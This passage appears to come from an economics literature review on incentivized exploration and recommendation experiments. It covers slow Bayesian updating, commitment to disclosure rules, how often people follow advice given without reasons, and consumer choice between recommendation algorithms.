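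Slow updating alone should not have caused the refusals in Scenario 1. Dasgupta and colleagues calculate that people with ordinary attitudes to risk should still follow if they move only 40 per cent of the way from their prior to the Bayesian answer. Slow updating matters more for exploration, because agents start out preferring the default, whereas these participants started with equal expected payoffs from the two options. In the example with a threshold of 0.8, an agent who moves only halfway would follow only if the threshold were 0.6 or lower. An agent who moves a fifth of the way or less would never try action 2 without being told that it had succeeded.

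Commitment is harder to judge from these experiments, because the software carried out the announced rule and participants had little reason to doubt it. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied commitment in the laboratory and found that people respond to it broadly as theory predicts, although some senders fail to take it into account and reveal too much. Ziegler's second experiment replaced the computer with human senders, who earned money each time a receiver invested. They typically chose the middle level, with its thin margin, and underestimated how much compliance falls as advice gets worse. Receivers followed human senders slightly less often than the computer. The software still showed receivers the true probabilities, so the experiment does not test whether people would believe a company's promise about its algorithm.

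Theorists often assume that people dislike recommendations without reasons. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024) starts from the claim that consumers prefer detailed supporting information, and the same concern motivates policies that show agents selected past outcomes. The experimental evidence is less clear. Dasgupta and colleagues cite *Beyond social influence* (Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald, 2024), which reports two online experiments with 1,280 people, as evidence that a recommendation can change behaviour without conveying a social norm. In a social-learning experiment by Schotter and co-authors, people were more willing to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy their action, although both carried the same information in equilibrium.

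In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) first measured participants' preferences and then had algorithms make personalized recommendations to them. Users chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm optimized for their utility alone. The study is about platforms that bias their recommendations, not exploration.

Some people also violate much weaker assumptions than Bayesian reasoning. Chakarov and colleagues assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. Yet in a study by Dasgupta and colleagues, 17 per cent of the participants who knew exactly what both options would pay them chose the lower-paying one at least once.
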